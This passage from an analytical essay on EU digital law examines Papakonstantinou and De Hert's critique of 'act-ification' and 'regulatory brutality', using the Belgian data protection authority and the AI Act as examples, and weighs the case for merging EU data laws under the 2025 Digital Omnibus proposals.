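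The smartwatch example supports Papakonstantinou and De Hert's prediction of multiple roles and overlapping duties, but GDPR mimesis explains little of the overlap. The closest overlap is between the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation, which both follow the product-safety model. The Data Act's user rights are closer to the GDPR's, but a watch that records health data would fall under both laws even if their structures were entirely different.

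### Regulatory brutality and the Belgian example

Papakonstantinou and De Hert use the term "regulatory brutality" to criticise the new rules, procedures and authorities that national systems have to absorb. They do not accuse the EU of breaking its own lawmaking rules. National governments take part through the Council, and the EU must still respect subsidiarity, the principle that it acts only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves.

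Their most concrete example, in a footnote, is data protection in Belgium. Before the GDPR, Belgium relied on criminal penalties, civil lawsuits and a data protection authority without coercive powers. The country had no experience of enforcing data protection through administrative fines. The GDPR required an authority with strong powers of its own, so Belgium had to change its system.

The authority's independence also caused conflict. The GDPR requires national authorities to be free from outside influence and to choose their own staff. When Belgium planned to reform its authority, the EDPB (2022) warned that ending the terms of its external members early might conflict with EU case law. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Opinion on preliminary draft law amending the act of 3 December 2017* warned that the reform risked new infringement proceedings against Belgium.

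De Hert sided with the authority and co-signed a newspaper article, *Pour une Autorité de protection des données indépendante et forte*, in which Degrave, Dehousse and colleagues (2022) accused Belgian policymakers of trying to control and bypass the body that the EU had imposed. One can defend an institution while objecting to how the EU introduces it. Van Cleynenbreugel (2023), in *Independent administrative authorities and the sectoral ‘Europeanisation’ of national administrative law*, notes that independent authorities are controversial in administrative law generally, so the difficulty extends beyond digital law. The 1995 data protection directive had already required "complete independence", so this part of the Belgian conflict did not begin with the GDPR.

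Most of the practical effects Papakonstantinou and De Hert describe are administrative. Staff at an agency that does not fit into the national civil service may have trouble getting paid or insured. Confusion between the roles of courts and agencies can delay help for the people a law is supposed to protect. New certification systems can take years to start working. Papakonstantinou and De Hert admit that these problems lie at the edge of the new laws, but think the problems matter once authorities begin to apply the laws.

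This complaint is in some tension with the one about mimesis. Copying the GDPR could make new EU laws less "brutal", because once Belgium has built an authority with GDPR-style powers, a later law that uses the same model is less foreign to its system.

### Why the authors do not call it primacy

EU law overrides conflicting national law under the principle of primacy. Papakonstantinou and De Hert argue that primacy does not describe regulatory brutality, because it applies only when two rules conflict. They say there is often no national rule to override in digital matters. The EU used to harmonise laws that member states had developed, as it did with data protection in 1995, but now it often writes the first rules itself.

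This holds better for the subject matter of the new laws than for their enforcement. Few countries had a general AI law before the EU did, but they all had courts, investigative powers and rules for public agencies. Belgium also had a working data protection system, so its case involves replacing existing national rules. Some countries also have their own digital rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, for example, worried that the draft AI Act might force France to set aside its rules on transparency in public-sector algorithms.

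The AI Act may limit member states more by preventing them from writing their own rules than by imposing new ones. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act covers nearly the whole policy field of AI but places substantive duties on only a fraction of systems. Member states have little freedom to regulate the rest. Papakonstantinou and De Hert deliberately exclude this loss of national freedom from their concept of act-ification because they are concerned with how EU rules interact with existing legal systems. This keeps the concept clear but omits what may be the Act's largest effect on national law.

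### A "necessary evil" with limits

Papakonstantinou and De Hert connect regulatory brutality to a distinction from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's *Law, Technology and Society* (2019). A lawmaker with a "regulatory-instrumentalist" mindset judges law by whether it achieves policy goals, while a "coherentist" judges it by whether its rules are consistent with one another. Brownsword sees a shift from coherentism to instrumentalism as new technologies emerge.

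Brownsword contrasted coherentist and instrumentalist lawmaking within a single legal system, whereas Papakonstantinou and De Hert apply the contrast to the relationship between national and EU law. They assume that national law is mostly coherentist and EU technology law mostly instrumentalist, and they argue that regulatory brutality arises where the two collide. The assumption is useful for describing the Belgian case, but they do not show that it is generally true. National governments also use law to achieve policy goals, and the EU's reuse of its product-safety framework for AI shows some concern for consistency.

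Papakonstantinou and De Hert think coherence may be overrated when technology changes fast, and they call regulatory brutality "a necessary evil" if Europe wants to remain a leader in regulating technology. But they do not accept damage to the basic structure of a national legal system. They believe the harm then outweighs the gains and people may turn against EU law.

To protect this limit, Papakonstantinou and De Hert propose either adding a new principle to the digital laws or changing Article 11(3) of the Treaty on European Union. That provision requires the Commission to consult widely so that the EU's actions are "coherent and transparent". They would add to it the words "in particular in view of Article 4 para. 2", which concerns respect for member states' national identities.

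The amendment would make the Commission consider national legal systems earlier, before it proposes a law, but it would not set a limit on how much a law may disrupt them. Article 4(2) already binds the EU, and because it protects fundamental political and constitutional structures, it would be hard to apply to the kinds of problem Papakonstantinou and De Hert describe, such as the pay of agency staff or the design of a certification system. Requiring the Commission to check how each proposal fits national enforcement systems would address these problems more directly, without a treaty change.

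### The confusion of name and legal form

Papakonstantinou and De Hert tie regulatory brutality to act-ification in a way that their own definition does not support. They write that EU law is directly applicable "by virtue of the act-ification phenomenon", leaving member states no flexibility, and that act-ification forces them to adapt their public administration to new agencies.

A law's name has neither effect, since direct application comes from choosing a regulation. DORA, a regulation without an official short title, applies directly, while NIS 2, a directive with one, still needs national laws. The authors probably use "act-ification" here as shorthand for the move from directives to regulations, which they had observed in the same laws. But the choice of instrument is separate from the choice of name, and someone can welcome memorable names while opposing the use of regulations.

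The criticism of regulatory brutality still holds after this correction, but the brutality needs a different explanation. Choosing a regulation makes the problem worse, because national parliaments cannot rewrite its rules in the terms of their own legal systems. Yet Papakonstantinou and De Hert's first example of brutality is the NIS Directive of 2016, which required every member state to create new procedures and authorities. A law's content can therefore be disruptive even when its form leaves room for adaptation.

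Regulations also leave more room than Papakonstantinou and De Hert suggest when they write that the newcomer cannot "budge even an inch". De Hert and Hajduk explain that the GDPR, the Data Governance Act and the Data Act let member states choose between an existing authority and a new one. The criticism is strongest where a law fixes both what an authority must do and how it must be organised, as the GDPR does with its requirements on independence.

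The concerns about GDPR mimesis do not depend on names either. If the AI Act were called the "Artificial Intelligence Regulation", the smartwatch company would have the same roles and duties.

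## Separate acts or one consolidated digital law

Papakonstantinou and De Hert did not criticise the EU for regulating technology through a stream of stand-alone acts instead of coherent, codified law, although the word "act-ification" might suggest that they did. In their 2022 article they note only that "a unified strategic approach is still missing". Their April 2021 post on the European Law Blog mentions a "recent battery of EU acts", but only to explain what prompted them to write about act-ification.

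Others do make the complaint, and in November 2025 the Commission partly accepted it by proposing to merge three data laws into the Data Act. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what "codified" means and on whether having separate laws causes the overlaps.

### Four ways to tidy up EU law

A national code usually sets out a whole field of law systematically, as the French civil code does. The EU uses "codification" in a more modest sense. Robinson (2016), in *Managing the EU Acquis*, distinguishes it from consolidation and recasting, and the omnibus is a fourth technique.

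| Technique | What the EU does | Does the substance change? | Does the result have legal force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | combines a law and its amendments in one text for information | no | no |
| Codification | adopts a new law that replaces a law and its amendments | no | yes |
| Recast | adopts a new law that replaces one or more laws and also changes the rules | yes | yes |
| Omnibus | adopts one law that amends several others, which usually stay separate | yes | yes |

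Most people who look up an amended EU law read the consolidated version. The EU's Publications Office usually posts it on EUR-Lex within two or three weeks of an amendment taking effect. The consolidated version omits the recitals, the opening statement of reasons that courts use to interpret a law.

Robinson thinks codification "has never worked well". For many years the Commission chose which laws to codify by how often they had been amended, with the tenth amendment as the latest point, and did not ask whether a new text would be useful. The institutions have to produce that text in all 24 languages, and they must start again if the law needs a substantive change before they finish. Readers gain little, because they already have the consolidated version, and the new law's number makes old references outdated.

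Codification in this sense would not resolve the complaint. If the EU codified the AI Act and the Data Act together, the smartwatch company would have the same roles and duties as before, but in one document. Removing overlaps requires a recast or a new law, and either would reopen negotiation of the political compromises behind the old rules.

Robinson also explains why the EU often has several laws for one field. Different Commission departments may draft related laws at different times, and every law needs a legal basis in the treaties, which may limit its scope. The GDPR, for example, is based on the treaty article on data protection, and the Data Act on the one on the internal market. Different legal bases make merging laws harder but not impossible, since the AI Act uses both articles.

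### Merged laws can have names too

The Animal Health Law has an official name and also merges earlier laws. When the Commission proposed it in 2013, almost 50 basic directives and regulations governed animal health, and the Commission wanted to simplify them into a single framework. The law left much of the detail to later Commission rules, so a vet still has to consult more than one text, but the basic principles are now in one place.

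The Union Customs Code of 2013 is a recast, and the Visa Code of 2009 brought together rules on short-stay visas. In the digital field, the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 replaced four directives on telecoms networks and services, although roaming and open internet access still have their own regulations.

Naming a law therefore does not prevent the EU from merging it with others, and a "Digital Act" could replace ten existing laws.

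### How fragmented are the digital laws?

In the CEPS inventory, Zenner and colleagues sort the laws into 12 themes. Their July 2025 table lists roughly 100 enacted laws, plus proposals and plans, and they write that even the best experts struggle to keep up. But the table includes any law relevant to digitalisation, such as those on value added tax, company mergers and toy safety, and not all of these would belong in a digital code. It also does not show how often two laws require the same work from the same company.

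In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament's industry committee, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) examine the overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR, seven other digital laws and the EU's general framework for product safety. They conclude that each law is well targeted individually, but that together they create considerable complexity.

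One of their examples is impact assessments. Suppose a city wants to use AI to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The GDPR generally requires it to assess the risks to people's data first. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the city will also have to assess the risks to fundamental rights and send the result to a market surveillance authority. The two assessments largely overlap but differ in scope, procedure and supervisor.

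Graux and colleagues see three general problems. Finding out which rules apply takes expertise that many organisations lack. A single AI system may fall under several laws and several authorities, whose interpretations can differ between countries and sectors. And because lawmakers developed each law in relative isolation, the laws have no common set of principles.

Papakonstantinou and De Hert then sketch an "ideal" system. The EU would begin with a statement of principles for all digital regulation and then adopt broad laws on subjects such as fundamental rights, competition and product compliance, with no separate AI Act or Data Act. Each country would preferably have a single digital regulator with several specialised chambers.

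Graux and colleagues call this model naïve in the short and medium term and offer it as a standard for judging reforms over about 20 years. Earlier in the same chapter, they give two reasons why AI might need its own legislation: AI systems can act in ways that nobody can fully predict, and risks can build up when several systems interact. They do not explain where rules for these problems would go without an AI Act.

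Papakonstantinou and De Hert's study makes a stronger case that EU digital laws lack coherence than that they should be consolidated. It relies on legal analysis and a literature review, which work well for finding overlapping provisions but not for measuring what they cost. Most of its short-term recommendations leave the laws separate. For the city, a standard template covering both assessments would remove much of the duplicated work.

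Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel (2025), in *Better Law-Making and Evaluation for the EU Digital Rulebook*, look for the cause in how the Commission prepares its proposals. They examined the impact assessments for the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They found that the Commission had greatly underestimated the cost of complying with the GDPR, especially for smaller firms, and that its analysis of the other two laws' economic effects was too weak.

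The report from the think tank CERRE recommends that future assessments check how a new law fits with existing laws and other proposals. It also recommends that Parliament and the Council assess their own substantial amendments, which could otherwise create overlaps that nobody has examined. CERRE names Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among the members that gave the project support or input. All three are subject to the Digital Markets Act, so they have an interest in the report's findings about costs, although CERRE states that the members bear no responsibility for the contents. The proposal to check for overlaps doesn't depend on those findings.

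### Integration without a merger

De Hert came closer to the complaint after the 2022 article, in his chapter *Post-GDPR lawmaking in the Digital Data Society* (2023), whose subtitle begins "mimesis without integration". He argues that EU lawmakers should carefully integrate new data laws with the GDPR's principles and rules, because otherwise the boundaries of data protection law can't work properly.

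In their introduction to *Data at the Boundaries of (European) Law*, Catanzariti and Curtin (2023) report that De Hert finds imitation in the NIS Directive, the EU's drone rules, the Data Governance Act and the AI Act. His explanations include very general rules, the spread of EU agencies, reliance on earlier legislative choices and a lack of creative legal thinking. These are more specific than the 2022 article's explanation, "new-found confidence", and some suggest the opposite, since a confident legislator would have less reason to reuse an old model.

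The EU can integrate its digital laws in De Hert's sense without combining them into one code. A new law can use the GDPR's terms where it deals with the same people, and state which law prevails where the two overlap. This would address his concern about boundaries while letting each law keep its own purpose.

Even a perfectly integrated text would depend on national enforcement. In *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation* (2026), which builds on the idea of regulatory brutality, Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello mapped how all 27 member states put four laws into practice: the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and the 2019 regulation on platforms' dealings with business users. They found that governments gave powers to different kinds of authority, some with little connection to the subject, and enforced the rules according to domestic priorities.

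Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello say this confirms that EU digital law disrupts national systems. Their findings also add to the evidence that regulations leave member states room for choice. The disruption was broader and more uneven where a law relied on national authorities than where enforcement was centralised. A single digital code might therefore not produce uniform law, because if authorities in the 27 member states enforced it, they could still apply it differently.

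### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two laws that people call the Digital Omnibus. One covered AI, and the other covered data, privacy and cybersecurity.

Parliament adopted the AI omnibus in June 2026, and the Slovenian news site Siol reported its entry into force in July in *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco*. The omnibus merged no laws and mainly delayed existing rules. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the city's benefits software, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system still took effect in August 2026.

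Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU only gave itself more time. That fairly describes the new dates, but it is less fair to the machinery change, which removed a real overlap.

The data omnibus would go much further:

| Existing law | What the Commission proposed |
|---|---|
| Data Act | amend it and add rules from the next three laws |
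| Data Governance Act | repeal it and move a simplified version of its rules to the Data Act |
| Open Data Directive | repeal it and move its rules on reusing public-sector data to the Data Act |
| Regulation on the free flow of non-personal data | repeal it and keep its ban on forcing companies to store data in one country |
| Regulation on platforms and business users | repeal it, since the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act cover much of the same ground |
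| GDPR | amend it, including the definition of personal data and the rules on using such data to train AI |
| ePrivacy Directive | move the cookie rules for personal data to the GDPR |
| NIS 2 Directive | create a single entry point for reporting security incidents |

For the data laws, this works much like a recast, because it combines existing texts and changes the rules at the same time. The merged law would still be called the Data Act, and the name "Data Governance Act" would disappear only a few years after the EU introduced it.

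The data omnibus is still a proposal in December 2026, so the laws it would repeal remain in force. Member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The Council must negotiate the final text with Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

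### The case for merging

The argument for merging is strongest for the data laws. They deal with related activities, have the same legal basis and use some of the same terms with different meanings. A merged law could have a single definition of "data holder", for example. Companies would also have fewer texts to compare, and lawmakers could see more easily when a new rule repeats an old one.

The expected savings are weaker evidence. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised savings at €5 billion by 2029. That forecast covers a package that also loosens and postpones rules, so it doesn't show how much the merger itself would save.

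Merging the Open Data Directive's rules into the Data Act, a regulation, would also take away some of the national flexibility whose loss Papakonstantinou and De Hert criticise.

### The case against

Laws with different aims often need different concepts. The Data Act gives a "user" a right to data, while the AI Act requires a "deployer" to operate a system responsibly, so a code that put both into one category would be shorter but less clear. This is a good reason not to merge the AI Act with the data laws, and a stronger reason not to merge either with the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of a few very large companies.

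Reopening a settled law also creates uncertainty. Companies, authorities and courts have worked with the GDPR since 2018, and new wording would reopen questions they have already answered. The AI omnibus caused a different kind of uncertainty, because companies preparing for the August 2026 deadline did not have a final postponement until July.

Critics worry most about weaker protection. Rudl (2026) argues in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council's position would often make data easier to use at the expense of privacy. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* on a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work. The Commission also made the proposal without a full impact assessment, a step that Bassini and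 colleagues want to strengthen.

The Council disputes that simpler rules mean less privacy. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who presented its position, promised to maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council's decision to keep the definition of personal data partly supports this, since it rejected one of the Commission's most far-reaching changes.

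Most of these criticisms concern the changes to the GDPR. The EU could drop those changes and still merge the data laws, since moving the Data Governance Act into the Data Act does not require a new definition of personal data or new rules for AI training. By putting everything in one proposal, the Commission tied a fairly technical merger to a dispute over fundamental rights. A separate recast of the four data laws would have been easier to judge on its merits.

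Some overlaps between laws can be addressed without merging the laws. A bank that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it under both the GDPR and DORA. Under the data omnibus, it could send its reports through one entry point run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, while the two laws and their supervisors would stay separate.
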